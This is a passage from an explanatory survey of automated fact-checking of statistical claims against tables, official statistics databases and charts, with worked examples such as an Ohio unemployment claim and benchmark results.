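Chen and colleagues checked 100 claims by hand and found that the software had linked only 58% of them to the right table cells. For those claims, its search included a correct program only 51% of the time. It therefore had a correct program to choose from for about 30% of all claims (0.58 × 0.51), yet 65% of its verdicts were right. Many of the right verdicts must have come from spurious programs, which reach the right answer by the wrong steps. This can easily happen because random guessing would get half the verdicts right.

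Zhong, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *LogicalFactChecker*, translate a claim into a logical form, a nested expression that spells out each operation. For the claim that a golf tournament's winning score in 2004 was less than 270, it is:

less(hop(filter_eq(Year; 2004); Score); 270)

Read from the inside out, the expression selects the row for 2004, takes its score and tests whether it is less than 270. The score was exactly 270, so the claim is false. LogicalFactChecker uses the expression to arrange small neural networks, one for each operation, and combines their output with a reading of the full text. It does not run the expression directly because TabFact had no correct programs to learn from and the translation could be wrong. This approach raised accuracy to 71.7% but loses the exact arithmetic that makes programs attractive.

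In *PASTA*, Gu, Fan and colleagues (2022) checked claims without programs, using a language model they had first trained on table operations. They generated 1.3 million true sentences about 20,000 tables, hid the important words and trained the model to fill them in. For example, if two television episodes had 3.82 and 3.80 million viewers, the model might have to supply "sum of" in a sentence giving their combined audience as 7.62 million. The sentences covered six operations: filtering, aggregating, comparing, ranking, finding extremes and counting distinct values.

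PASTA reached 89.3% accuracy on TabFact. On the harder claims it reached 85.6%, 4.7 points above the previous best. About two of those points came from starting with a newer language model, DeBERTaV3, and the rest from the extra training and the way PASTA arranges the table. It was weakest on counting distinct values, at 79.1%, and its errors more often involved large tables and claims with several operations.

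The training did not carry over well to SciTab, where *A Multi-Agent Approach* lists PASTA's macro-F1 as 33, about the same as guessing. Part of the drop is probably because PASTA was trained to give only two verdicts and SciTab has three.

Large language models made it possible to write a new program for each claim instead of combining ready-made functions. At first this did not help on SciTab. In 2023, a model that wrote Python scored 63.8 on the true and false claims, while InstructGPT scored 68.1 by answering directly.

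The computer also has to run the program. In a prompt from *Breaking the Chain* (2026), the model writes a query for a TabFact claim and then states the result without running the query. That result is the model's prediction, and it may not match what the query would return. *From Tables to Quantified Statements* (2026) checks sentences that language models write about tables. A model turns each sentence into a Python function, which the computer runs on the source table.

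### Does running code help?

Du and colleagues gave models the same short instruction and four ways to check a claim: answering immediately, reasoning step by step in words, querying the table in SQL (a standard database language), or writing Python. These are the accuracies:

| Method | GPT-4o, TabFact | GPT-4o, SciTab | Qwen3-32B, TabFact | Qwen3-32B, SciTab |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate answer | 73.2 | 65.0 | 64.1 | 52.9 |
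| Reasoning in words | 87.8 | 69.2 | 84.5 | 66.4 |
| SQL | 90.0 | 64.1 | 86.4 | 61.5 |
| Python | 90.2 | 63.4 | 85.9 | 58.0 |

Most of the improvement on TabFact came from step-by-step reasoning, and using code added only one or two points. On SciTab, using code lowered accuracy by 5 to 8 points compared with reasoning in words.

Poor instructions caused some of this loss. Du and colleagues used software that compares successful and failed attempts and adds rules to the instructions. With the new rules, Qwen3-32B's accuracy with Python on SciTab rose from 58.0% to 69.2%, slightly better than its best result from reasoning in words. With SQL, its accuracy rose from 61.5% to 66.2%, and it used SQL for 35% of claims, down from 90%. Evidently the model had been writing queries for claims that it could check just by reading the table.

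Other work covers more kinds of tables. *Atomic Reasoning for Scientific Table Claim Verification* (2025) adds claims from materials science, medicine and finance. *V-tableR1* (2026) works from pictures of tables and trains a model to identify the cells it will use before it calculates. Rewarding the model for correct intermediate steps raised its TabFact accuracy from 83.9% to 88.0%.

The highest scores come from a 2026 contest based on *SciClaimEval* (2026), a collection of claims about tables and figures in scientific papers. *SciTrue* (Bao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used recent models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 and scored 98.4% in two categories that supplied tables as structured data. However, the contest's design made a high score easier to reach. Most claims appear twice, once with the original evidence and once with a slightly altered copy, and the score is the share of these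 pairs with both verdicts right.

Bao and colleagues matched the identical claims and labelled the version with stronger support as true and the other as false. On the development data, this raised their score from 72.2% to 93.5%. The contest allowed it, but a newspaper claim does not come with an altered copy of its evidence. The 98.4% is therefore weak evidence of how often these models would be right about a single claim and table.

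### Errors that remain

Running code removes most arithmetic mistakes, but a program can still calculate with the wrong cells. In 2023, Lu and colleagues examined 50 claims that their Python-writing model got wrong. The program had used the wrong cells in half of them. Another 22% involved ambiguous wording, 20% calculation errors and 8% other programming mistakes.

The calculation errors came from the way computers store decimals. In Python, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, so a test for exact equality with 0.3 fails. A program should allow a tolerance based on the claim's wording, as described earlier. This tolerance matters on SciTab, where a third of the false claims in a sample of 60 were false because they used the wrong approximation word.

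Du and colleagues did a similar analysis of 20 errors that Qwen3-32B made on SciTab when using Python, some of which had more than one cause. Six involved the code, and in four of those the program failed to run. Three involved faulty reasoning, such as misunderstanding the claim. Fourteen involved problems with the data: vague claims, information missing from the table or wrong labels in SciTab. The sample is small, but it suggests that better programming alone would not prevent most errors.

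Vague claims are hard to check with code, which needs an exact rule. If a paper says that one method is "significantly better" than another, it could mean that the difference is large or that it is statistically significant, and the table may not have the data to test for statistical significance. Checking a comparison also requires knowing whether higher or lower values are better. When reasoning in words, Qwen3-32B sometimes treated a lower error rate as a worse result.

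Du and colleagues found that the Python programs often contained retyped copies of the table or individual cells, which introduced mistakes. Loading the original table directly would avoid this. A developer can also have the program print the rows and columns it used, so a person can spot a total row counted as a district or a number taken from the wrong column.

No program can detect every error in the table itself. In many of the contest claims that Bao and colleagues' system got wrong, someone had altered the evidence by swapping labels, but the table or figure still looked consistent. If the names Alder and Hazel changed places in the unemployment table, a correct program would report Hazel's rate as 6.1%, and only another source could show that it was really 3.9%.

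## Checking claims against databases of official statistics

Statistical offices publish thousands of data series, and many of them measure nearly the same thing. To check a claim, software must first work out which series the speaker meant. It can then write a query, which runs on the data much like the programs in the previous section.

### One Ohio claim, several unemployment rates

Senator Rob Portman made the Ohio unemployment claim in a television interview in August 2012. Feran (2012) checked it for PolitiFact in *Rob Portman says Ohio's jobless rate would top 10 percent*. The 7.2% was the official rate for July, with 417,937 people unemployed in a labour force of about 5.77 million.

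"Over 10%" is harder to check, because the US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes several broader rates. Its *Alternative Measures of Labor Underutilization for States* (2012) gives these averages for Ohio over the year to June 2012:

| Measure | Who counts | Base | Ohio |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-3 (the official definition) | People without work who are looking for it | Labour force | 8.0% |
| U-4 | U-3 plus people who looked in the past year but stopped because they believed there were no jobs | Labour force plus the added people | 8.3% |
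| U-5 | U-4 plus people who looked in the past year but stopped for any other reason | Labour force plus all the added people | 9.2% |
| U-6 | U-5 plus part-time workers who want full-time work | Same as U-5 | 14.0% |

Portman was talking about people who had stopped looking for work, so U-5 fits his words best. At 9.2%, it doesn't support his claim. U-6 is well over 10%, but it includes people who have jobs.

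His figure came from a different calculation. In December 2007, 66% of Americans aged 16 and over were working or looking for work, and the share had since fallen. Portman's office treated everyone missing from the labour force as unemployed. It had done this only for the whole country, so Feran repeated the calculation for Ohio's 9.04 million people:

labour force at 66% = 0.66 × 9.04 million = 5.966 million

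missing people = 5.966 − 5.77 = 0.196 million

unemployment rate = (0.418 + 0.196) / 5.966 = 10.3%

This gives a figure over 10%, but it counts people who retired or went to college as unemployed. The Congressional Budget Office had estimated that about a third of the national fall in participation had causes other than the recession, such as ageing. Removing a third of the missing people from the Ohio calculation lowers the rate to 9.3%, which does not support the claim. PolitiFact rated it Half True.

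Portman could have given two correct unemployment rates for the same period, 8.0% by the official definition and 9.2% including people who had recently stopped looking for work. Comparing July's 7.2% with the yearly 9.2% would exaggerate the difference between the two definitions, which is 1.2 percentage points for the same period. Those two figures also come from different methods. A state's official rate comes from a statistical model that combines the household survey with other data, so it can differ from the survey's own U-3 rate (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2015).

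### From the sentence to a query

For each part of the claim, the software has to do the following:

1. Choose the measure, such as U-3 or U-5.
2. Identify the place. Portman's office had supplied national figures for a claim about Ohio.
3. Set the period.
4. Choose a formula. Here it is a single value, but other claims need a difference, a share or a growth rate.
5. Run the query.
6. Compare the result with the claim, including any qualifier such as "over".
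7. Show the result with its source, so that a person can check it.

For the second part of Portman's claim, the query might be:

```
SELECT rate FROM state_rates
WHERE state = 'Ohio' AND measure = 'U-5'
AND period = '2011 Q3 to 2012 Q2'
```

The query returns 9.2, which is not over 10. If the software chooses U-6 instead, the query returns 14.0 and the claim passes. Both queries run without an error and use the same official table. Kekatos and colleagues warn about a similar problem with logical proofs, where a mistranslated claim can produce a "confidently wrong certificate". The software should therefore show the definition of the measure it used as well as a link to the official table.

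### Looking up one property at a time

Early systems handled claims that could be checked against a single value. *Identification and Verification of Simple Claims about Statistical Properties* (Vlachos and Riedel, 2015) used 16 properties of countries and regions, such as population and inflation, from Freebase, a knowledge base that stores facts as entries like "Lesotho, population, 2,193,843".

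To recognise claims, Vlachos and Riedel's software learned phrases such as "the population of X is" without hand-labelled examples. It collected phrases that linked a place to a number in web pages, then kept those whose numbers came close to the Freebase values. An unrelated phrase could match by coincidence. For example, "tourists visited X" appeared with 68 million for France, which is close to the country's population of 66 million. Vlachos and Riedel reduced such errors by favouring phrases that matched many places.

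The check itself was a percentage error:

error = |claimed value − database value| / database value

The claim that Lesotho has "nearly 2 million" people has an error of about 9%. The software reported this error score, and readers had to judge for themselves whether the claim was accurate.

Vlachos and Riedel inspected the 7,092 claims that the software found and judged that it had identified 60% correctly. The share was 100% for renewable freshwater, 90% for population, 49% for gross national income (GNI) per person and 0% for internet users. The software confused GNI per person with gross domestic product (GDP) per person because the values are often similar. It also sometimes mistook the working population for the whole population, and it took the 90 in "The population of Tajikistan is 90 % Muslim" as the country's population.

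*An Extensible Framework for Verification of Numerical Claims* (Thorne and Vlachos, 2017) added support for dates and for many tables. The system finds all the entries for the place named in the claim, then uses a classifier to keep the properties that seem to fit the wording. If any remaining value is close enough to the claimed one, it labels the claim True.

They entered the system in a Full Fact competition, where journalists had chosen 40 claims. Only 11 could be checked with a single lookup, and the judges gave the system 7.5 points out of 11. It lost half a point for an explanation that was not fully correct. Two other errors came from mistakes in the source data.

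A larger test used claims from the 2015 study. For each claim, an average of nearly six wrong properties scored at least as high as the right one. This did not cause any false claims to pass, because the wrong properties had very different values. But the rule is risky for closely related measures. For example, the system could accept a claim that Ohio's official unemployment rate averaged 8.3% in the year to June 2012, because the broader U-4 rate was 8.3%, even though the official rate was 8.0%.

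### Ranking thousands of possible queries

*Verifying Text Summaries of Relational Data Sets* (Jo, Trummer and colleagues, 2018) presents AggChecker, a tool that checks an article against the dataset it summarises. Like a spell checker, it marks claims that seem wrong, and it lets the user correct how it interprets them.

One of their examples is a FiveThirtyEight article about suspensions in American football, which says that of four lifetime bans, "one was for gambling". The dataset does not contain the phrase "lifetime ban". It has a column for the number of games, where "indef" means an indefinite suspension. AggChecker finds the right query as follows:

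1. It takes keywords from the claim, nearby sentences and headlines, and gives more weight to words close to the number.
2. It matches the keywords with columns, values and operations such as "count" or "average", then combines these into possible queries.
3. It runs the most promising queries, often tens of thousands for one article.
4. It raises the probability of queries whose results match the number in the article.
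5. It learns which columns the article's claims usually involve, and repeats the process with that information.

AggChecker ultimately gave a probability of 0.197 to the query that counted only indefinite gambling suspensions and 0.059 to the one that counted all gambling suspensions. The claim's wording alone favored the broader query, but that query returned 5, while the narrower one returned 1, the number in the article. Most of the article's other claims also involved the column for the number of games, which the narrower query used.

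Jo and colleagues tested AggChecker on 392 claims in 53 articles; 12% of the claims were wrong. The system ranked the right query first for 58.4% of claims and in the top five for 68.4%, even though the datasets allowed nearly 38 billion possible queries on average. Without a person's help, it found 34 of the 48 errors (70.8%), but it also flagged about 60 correct claims, so only 36.2% of the claims it flagged were wrong.

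AggChecker was much more useful when a person worked with it. Eight participants, mostly computer science students, checked claims six times as fast with it as by writing their own queries. They found all the errors in their test articles, though there were only three.

Some errors had ordinary causes. The football article says three of the lifetime bans were for repeated substance abuse, while the dataset shows four. The author explained that the data had changed after publication and that the text should have changed too.

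Favouring queries that return the claimed number is sensible for proofreading articles in which 88% of claims are right, but much riskier for the claims that fact-checkers select, most of which are not true. With billions of possible queries, a wrong one will often return the claimed number. A system that searched this way for Portman's "over 10%" might select U-6 or the participation calculation because they match his figure.

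### Scrutinizer keeps experts involved

The International Energy Agency (IEA) checks its annual report before publication. The 2018 edition had 661 pages, and three experts checked each of its 1,539 statistical claims over several months. Authors write early drafts using provisional estimates, so up to 40% of the claims change in the first round.

*Scrutinizer* (Karagiannis, Saeed and colleagues, 2020) presents a system designed to speed up this work. Four classifiers suggest a table, row, column and formula for each claim. Experts confirm or correct the suggested table, row and column, and the software then tries possible formulas with the values it has found. The experts' answers also become training data for later claims.

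For a claim that global electricity demand grew by 3% in 2017, the row is electricity demand, the columns are 2016 and 2017, and the formula is annual growth:

growth = (later value / earlier value)^(1 / number of years) − 1

If a draft gave the figure as 2.5%, Scrutinizer would find no suitable query with that result and suggest 3% as a correction. For vague wording, such as the report's claim that oil use in road transport "scarcely grows" after 2025, Scrutinizer calculates the increase, 0.012 million barrels a day each year, and the expert decides whether the description is fair.

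In a test of Scrutinizer, seven IEA experts each checked claims for 20 minutes. The three who used their normal tools averaged 7 claims, and the four who used Scrutinizer averaged 23. Scrutinizer's users rejected a few correct claims, but a majority vote among any three of them removed these errors.

The test conditions favoured Scrutinizer, because Karagiannis and colleagues had trained it on all the checked claims, apparently including those in the test, and chose test claims that used the ten most common formulas. They also simulated a team checking the whole report with a system that had no earlier training. The estimated time fell from 4.1 weeks to 1.7 even though the classifiers averaged only 47% accuracy, so a short list of suggestions can evidently save time even when the top one is often wrong.

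### StatCheck and French official statistics

A newsroom that checks politicians has to search far more data than one organisation's tables. Balalau, Ebel and colleagues (2022), in *Fact-checking Multidimensional Statistic Claims in French*, describe StatCheck, which computer scientists developed with journalists at the French public broadcaster Radio France. (The similarly named statcheck program, which finds inconsistent results in research papers, is a different tool.)

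StatCheck covers the complete data of INSEE, the French statistical office, and Eurostat, the statistical office of the European Union. Adding Eurostat to an earlier system for INSEE made the database about ten times as large, according to *Statistical Claim Checking*. The developers tested StatCheck on hundreds of millions of facts and on French presidential debates.

"Multidimensional" means that a figure depends on several categories. An unemployment rate might apply to women under 25 in one region in one quarter. If a politician mentions only young people, the software still has to choose a sex, a region and a period, or find the totals that cover everyone.

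Barret's *From data to journalism* (2024) describes StatCheck as a tool for finding statistics and analysing political speech, used with FranceInfo's fact-checking team. This suggests that it mainly helps journalists find the right table, rather than giving them a verdict. For an earlier step in checking, Balalau, Galizzi and colleagues later trained a small language model to spot mentions of things that statistical offices measure regularly, such as unemployment (*Improved Detection of Statistical Entities*).

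### Connecting language models to official data

Google released DataGemma in September 2024 to reduce how often language models invent statistics. It connected Google's Gemma models to Data Commons, a public collection of statistics from many official sources, in two ways. In one, the model wrote a question for Data Commons beside each statistic in its answer, and software used it to look up the official figure. In the other, the model turned the user's question into several questions for Data Commons, and a second model wrote an answer from the resulting tables.

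In 2025 Google released a Data Commons server that lets other language models search the collection and request data. These tools make official figures easier to reach, but they don't solve the problem in the Ohio claim. A system still has to match a question about "unemployment including people who stopped looking" to U-5 rather than U-6.

Some systems, such as Aletheia, the fact-checking tool in *The Data Says Otherwise* (2024), let users select or upload the dataset themselves. A GPT model can help them judge whether it is suitable. Aletheia then calculates the answer from the data instead of relying on the language model's memory.

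In *Task-Oriented Automatic Fact-Checking with Frame-Semantics*, Devasier, Putta and colleagues (2025) instead use software to retrieve data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which publishes statistics on its mostly rich member countries. A language model then gives one of five verdicts from True to False. They instruct the model to use only the retrieved data, "regardless of its perceived relevance", and none of the five verdicts means "not enough information". So if the search returns the wrong measure, the model still has to use it to judge the claim.

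*Frame-Guided Synthetic Claim Generation for Automatic Fact-Checking Using High-Volume Tabular Data* (2026) creates test claims from 434 OECD tables averaging 596,552 rows each. It covers six common types of claim but leaves out ratios, partly because unambiguous examples were hard to generate automatically. The omission is significant because many political claims are about rates and shares.

### ClaimDB tests claims over whole databases

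*ClaimDB* (Theologitis, Dammu and colleagues, 2026) tests language models on databases too large to read. The collection has 53,368 claims and 80 databases. On average, the database for a claim has about 11 tables and 4.6 million records, or roughly 110 million tokens if converted to text.

The claims are based on an existing set of questions with expert-checked SQL queries. Theologitis and colleagues kept questions that required work across much of a database, such as averaging or sorting, and ran the queries to get the answers. GPT-5 then wrote claims that the answers supported, claims that they contradicted, and claims that the database could not settle. Screening by three other language models removed about 14% of the claims.

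Each of 30 models could run up to 20 SQL queries per claim. The test had about 1,000 claims, divided equally among the three labels. This table gives overall accuracy and the percentage of each kind of claim that a model labelled correctly:

| Model | Accuracy | Supported | Contradicted | Not enough information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 82.7 | 75.4 | 95.2 | 77.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 80.9 | 79.6 | 95.2 | 68.2 |
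| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.1 | 79.9 | 93.4 | 67.3 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 74.0 | 66.9 | 68.8 | 86.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.1 | 30.6 | 31.1 | 94.0 |

Seventeen of the 30 models scored below 55%. GPT-5 mini scored 36.7% without access to the database, which is close to guessing, so it was not simply reproducing memorized answers.

The best models rejected claims too often. Of the claims GPT-5 mini labelled "contradicted", 29% were either true or impossible to settle with the data. Qwen3 8B instead labelled most of the claims it could have checked "not enough information". For a newsroom, wrongly accusing a speaker is probably worse than leaving a claim unchecked, but a system that rarely gives a verdict is not much use either.

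Very few of the errors came from broken queries. 93% of GPT-5 mini's SQL queries and 99% of Claude Haiku 4.5's ran successfully, and the failures were spread evenly between right and wrong verdicts. A query that runs can still retrieve the wrong data, as in the Ohio example.

ClaimDB is easier than real fact-checking in one important respect, because each claim comes with the right database. GPT-5 wrote the claims from clear questions with known answers, whereas a politician making a claim may not have any particular statistic in mind. Two thirds of the "not enough information" claims in the test are opinions or "what if" statements, which a fact-checker would normally discard before searching for data. The models tested were fairly small and have since been overtaken, so current systems may do considerably better.

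### Is finding the measure harder than the arithmetic?

In their 2026 survey, Kekatos and colleagues write that for real numerical claims "the difficulty is less the arithmetic than recovering the intended measure". The error analyses are mostly consistent with this, although none was designed to test it.

Vlachos and Riedel's software confused GNI with GDP when checking claims that required calculating only a percentage error. AggChecker used an ordinary database program that calculates reliably, but it ranked the right query first for only 58.4% of claims. Choosing the row was among the hardest steps in Scrutinizer, partly because there were more rows than columns to choose from. In the IEA's tables, the row often identifies the measure, such as electricity demand. On SciTab, discussed in the previous section, wrong-cell errors also outnumbered calculation errors.

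However, these studies don't separate a wrong measure from other mistakes in the query. AggChecker could choose the right column and then count the wrong group, as it nearly did with the gambling bans. Missing data and mistakes in the database also cause errors.

Arithmetic is also easy only when ordinary code does it, and exact calculation can prevent errors. Kekatos and colleagues describe VeriFin, which checks financial claims against company filings using a solver that applies exact rules. It accepted none of 600 incorrect claims, while the systems it was compared with accepted between 6 and 92.

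An example in the ClaimDB paper shows that checking one claim can require several kinds of data. In August 2025, Donald Trump said that Washington, D.C. had 41 homicides per 100,000 people, the highest rate "anywhere in the world". Theologitis and colleagues suggest checking this with the city police's file of crime incidents, but that file can provide only the number of homicides. Calculating the rate also requires a population figure, and checking the ranking requires comparable rates for other cities. The division is easy once someone has found these figures and decided which cities to compare.

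### What fact-checkers leave to people

Fact-checkers mostly use software to find claims and evidence, and make the final judgement themselves. Fact-checkers around the world use Full Fact's AI tools to monitor public debate and find misinformation. Full Fact's own checks of statistics involve choices that would be hard to automate. For example, the Conservative politician Helen Whately claimed that pensioner poverty had halved in 30 years, thanks in part to her party. Full Fact found that it had halved by at least one measure, but that most of the fall happened under Labour. As with Boris Johnson's growth figure, a database query could confirm the number without showing who was in government.

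PolitiFact also went outside the databases to check the Ohio claim. Feran learned about the participation calculation by asking Portman's staff where the figure came from. Without their reply, a checker would have had to guess which of the broader measures Portman meant. For an earlier version of the claim, PolitiFact had spoken to an economist at the Bureau of Labor Statistics, who said the Bureau would never assume that all the extra people in a larger labour force would be unemployed.

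Journalists have also been reluctant to rely on automatic verdicts. *Automated Fact-Checking for Assisting Human Fact-Checkers* (Nakov, Corney and colleagues, 2021) reported that journalists did not consider these verdicts credible enough for challenging politicians during live events. Finding an earlier fact-check of the same claim seemed more useful. However, verdicts on statistical claims can become outdated. Nakov and colleagues give the example of a claim about infection rates that is wrong today but correct next week. The software therefore has to rerun the query on the latest data before anyone reuses the verdict.

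## Checking claims against charts

Some statistics are published only as charts. A report may print a line graph without the figures behind it, or a politician may post a bar chart with a claim about what it shows. Software that checks a claim against such a chart has to recover the numbers from the image, and a small mistake can change the verdict.

### How a reading error flips a verdict

Suppose a bar chart shows solar electricity by region, with a grey bar for 2014 and a blue bar for 2024 in each region. The claim is that output in one region, Northland, more than doubled. To check it, the software has to:

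1. Find the two bars above the label "Northland".
2. Use the legend to work out which bar belongs to which year.
3. Estimate the value of each bar from the axis.
4. Divide the 2024 value by the 2014 value and see whether the result is above 2.

For step 3, it can measure the bars in pixels, the dots that make up the image:

value = value at the bottom of the axis + height of the bar / pixels per unit

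The axis here starts at zero and has 6 pixels for each terawatt-hour. The grey bar is 120 pixels tall, or 20 terawatt-hours, and the blue bar is 246 pixels tall, or 41 terawatt-hours. The ratio is 41 / 20 = 2.05, so the claim is true. If the software puts the top of the grey bar 6 pixels too high, it reads 21 instead of 20, the ratio falls to 1.95, and the verdict becomes False.

A mistake in step 2 is worse. Swapping the two colours turns a doubling into a halving.

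It is possible to work out how precise the readings must be. If the smaller value is a, the larger value is b, and each reading could be wrong by up to e, the claim is safe only if:

b − e > 2 × (a + e), which means e < (b − 2a) / 3

Suppose software is checking a claim that electricity output more than doubled, and it reads values of 20 and 41 terawatt-hours from a chart. To confirm the claim, the error in each reading has to be below a third of a terawatt-hour, or 2 pixels on this chart. If the readings were 20 and 50, the error could be ten times as large. When its readings are not precise enough, the software should look for the data behind the chart or answer "not enough information".

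Many charts print their values, which makes claims easier to check. Akhtar, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *ChartCheck*, found these labels on about half of 100 sampled web charts. Without labels, the type of chart matters. People read bar charts more accurately than pie charts because they compare lengths better than areas, according to research cited in *Towards Understanding Graphical Perception in Large Multimodal Models* (2025).

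### Converting the chart or judging the image

One design converts the chart into a table, often with a model called DePlot, and then checks the claim against the table as described earlier. The other uses a vision-language model, which accepts images as well as text, to check the claim directly against the chart.

A table extracted from a chart keeps only labels and values. Akhtar and colleagues point out that it therefore cannot be used to check a claim that refers to a colour in the chart. The table may also omit shaded uncertainty bands and the axis's starting point. It presents estimates as if they were exact, so a reader who sees 21 in a cell cannot tell that the bar might stand for 20. DePlot also made errors, such as inventing labels that were missing or hard to read, confusing similar colours, and repeating or dropping rows.

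A model that judges the image directly can use the chart's colours and layout, but it may not leave a record of the values it read. Without that record, a person can't tell whether a wrong verdict came from misreading a bar or from bad arithmetic. Asking the model for an explanation helps only if the explanation is sound. Students who rated GPT-4V explanations for ChartCheck found about half completely wrong or with major errors, though nearly all were fluent. The errors included describing 45% as "more than half".

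ChartCheck compared the two designs on several types of chart. These are the percentages of correct verdicts from two systems trained on its claims, one using DePlot's tables and the other, MatCha, using the image:

| Chart type | Claims | Table first | Image directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bar | 104 | 81.7 | 64.4 |
| Pie | 146 | 76.7 | 66.4 |
| 3D pie | 39 | 66.7 | 39.0 |
| Line | 122 | 62.2 | 59.0 |

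Both systems scored lower on charts with legends. The table-first system scored 75.2% on charts without a legend and 65.3% on charts with one, while MatCha fell from 65.2% to 56.8%. On images containing several charts, the table-first system scored 50.0%, below MatCha's 58.3%.

The advantage of the table-first design depended heavily on the model that read the table. With DeBERTa, a text classifier, the design averaged 73.8% over the two test sets. With TAPAS, a model built for tables, it averaged 60.8%, slightly below MatCha's 62.8%. GPT-4V reached 72.9% from the image without training on these claims, so the 2023 results don't show which design is better.

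Later work tried giving the model both. Su, Si and colleagues (2025), in *ClimateViz*, tested six general-purpose models on charts from climate agencies, with and without a DePlot table. The models either received no solved examples or a few of them, and answered with only a label. These are the accuracies:

| Model | Chart, no examples | Chart and table, no examples | Chart, with examples | Chart and table, with examples |
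|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 | 76.2 | 57.6 | 57.4 | 56.6 |
| Qwen 2.5-VL | 68.3 | 60.8 | 67.3 | 77.8 |
| GPT-4o | 67.8 | 64.3 | 63.3 | 68.3 |
| InternVL 2.5 | 65.8 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 77.8 |
| o3 | 59.3 | 64.0 | 61.3 | 65.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 39.4 | 47.2 | 54.5 | 79.4 |

Adding the table lowered the scores of four of the six models when they were given no examples, but raised the scores of five when they were given examples. The examples may have taught the models how to combine the table with the chart. But changing the instructions moved scores by 15 or 20 points, which suggests that any single score here is a poor measure of how well a model reads charts.

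### How far models trail people

Akhtar, Cocarascu and Simperl (2023) introduced ChartFC, the first dataset for this task, in *Reading and Reasoning over Chart Images for Evidence-based Automated Fact-Checking*. They took claims from TabFact, cut each table down to the relevant columns and drew it as a bar chart. Their system, ChartBERT, extracts the chart's text and its position and turns them into phrases such as "athlete is usain bolt when rank is 1". It got 63.8% of verdicts right, compared with 55.6% for always answering "supported".

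Poor chart reading explains only part of that low score. A table-checking model given the underlying data for the same claims scored 69.3%, so most of the errors would probably have remained even with perfect reading. None of the 75 image-based systems tested did better than ChartBERT. Akhtar and colleagues analysed one of these systems by type of reasoning and found that it was right on only 38% of claims that needed a calculation, such as a sum.

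ChartCheck used real charts from Wikimedia Commons instead of the artificial ones, and later collections used scientific figures. The table gives the best result in each paper. ChartFC, ChartCheck and SciVer have two possible verdicts, and the other two collections have three.

| Collection | Claims | Evidence | Measure | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChartFC | 15,886 | Artificial bar charts | Accuracy | 63.8 | – |
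| ChartCheck | 10,480 | 1,683 charts from the web | Accuracy | 73.8 | 95.7 |
| ClimateViz | 49,862 | 2,896 climate charts | Accuracy | 84.6 | 89.3 |
| SciVer | 3,000 | Charts, tables and text from 1,113 papers | Accuracy | 77.7 | 93.8 |
| MuSciClaims | 1,515 | Figures from physics, chemistry and biology papers | Macro-F1 | 72 | – |

The gap on ClimateViz looks small because o3 reached 84.6% when it listed facts from the chart along with its verdict. It scored 59.3% when it gave only the verdict. Listing facts barely affected GPT-4o's score and lowered Gemini 2.5's. The paper also lists 85.7% for Gemini with a table and an explanation, but the macro-F1 of 57.3 beside it is too low for both figures to be right. The human score comes from a sample of 150 claims.

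In a sample of 300 ClimateViz claims, 79% needed three or four kinds of reasoning to check, such as reading a value, comparing two dates and averaging over a decade.

*SciVer* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) measured how the gap between models and human experts grows with difficulty. On claims that need one piece of information, o4-mini scored 85.0% and the experts 100%. On claims that also need specialist knowledge, o4-mini scored 67.6% and the experts 90.0%. The experts judged only 40 claims, so their scores are rough. Many SciVer claims depend on tables or text as well as charts.

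For *MuSciClaims*, Lal, Kashi and colleagues (2025) took claims from published papers and edited them to contradict the figure, for instance by changing "high concentration" to "low concentration". When GPT-4o answered immediately, it accepted 93% of the supported claims but recognised only 23% of the contradicted ones, which are the ones a fact-checker most needs to catch. The newer o3 was more balanced, accepting 74% of the supported claims and recognising 61% of the contradicted ones.

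A much larger collection, *M2-Verify* (2026), has 469,000 examples from 16 scientific fields. Its figures include X-rays and diagrams of neural networks, so a score on the whole collection would not measure chart reading alone.

### Charts that mislead by design

A chart can contain correct data and still give the wrong impression. *The Perils of Chart Deception* (2025) lists several misleading axis choices, including starting a bar chart's axis above zero, inverting the axis and plotting two variables on different scales.

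Suppose two bars stand for 42 and 44, and the axis starts at 40. The bars are 2 and 4 units tall, so the second looks twice as large, although its value is less than 5% higher. Software that compares heights would accept a claim that the figure had doubled, but it would reject the claim if it included the value at the bottom of the axis, as in the formula above.

A chart with two vertical axes can make very different changes look the same. Suppose unemployment rises from 4% to 5%, a relative increase of 25%, on an axis that runs from 4 to 5, and population rises from 50 to 51 million, an increase of 2%, on an axis that runs from 50 to 51. Both lines climb from the bottom of the chart to the top.

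A chart distorts the pace of change if it shows uneven time intervals as equal. For example, if a chart spaces 2000, 2010, 2020, 2021 and 2022 evenly, a quantity that grows by the same amount every year seems to level off after 2020.

*Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (2026) tests models by pairing each misleading chart with a faithful one drawn from the same data and asking about both. If a model answers correctly only on the faithful version, the misleading design probably caused the error. The test includes 100 charts with cut-off axes, 100 with double axes, 100 with inverted axes and 100 distorted pie or ring charts.

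*Is this chart lying to me?* (2025) tests whether software can identify how a chart misleads. One of its methods applies fixed rules to the axis labels and their positions, which can reveal a cut-off or inverted axis, a second axis or uneven intervals. The method needs this information because a table of the chart's data doesn't record how the axes were drawn. It also depends on extracting the axes correctly, so the researchers test it with both the true axis data and data extracted by software.

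A converter that correctly reads 42 and 44 avoids the false conclusion, but it doesn't warn readers that the chart exaggerates the difference. A useful checker would both read the values correctly and warn readers about the exaggeration.

Even a perfect detector of bad chart design would miss many misleading posts. ChartCheck cites a 2023 study in which Lisnic and colleagues analyzed Twitter posts and found that people mislead with charts mostly through faulty arguments about them, such as inferring a cause from a correlation or choosing convenient dates (covered in a later section).

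### Is vision still the weak point?

The models in the main chart tests date from 2025 or earlier. Current models probably do better, but newer tests still show weaknesses in vision. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try but averaged 85.8% on a measure that requires consistent answers across repeated tries and closely related questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with visual perception than with text.

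The mix of questions explains some of that 73%. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 316 of the 544 questions (58%) include an image. Kelly and colleagues also built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong.

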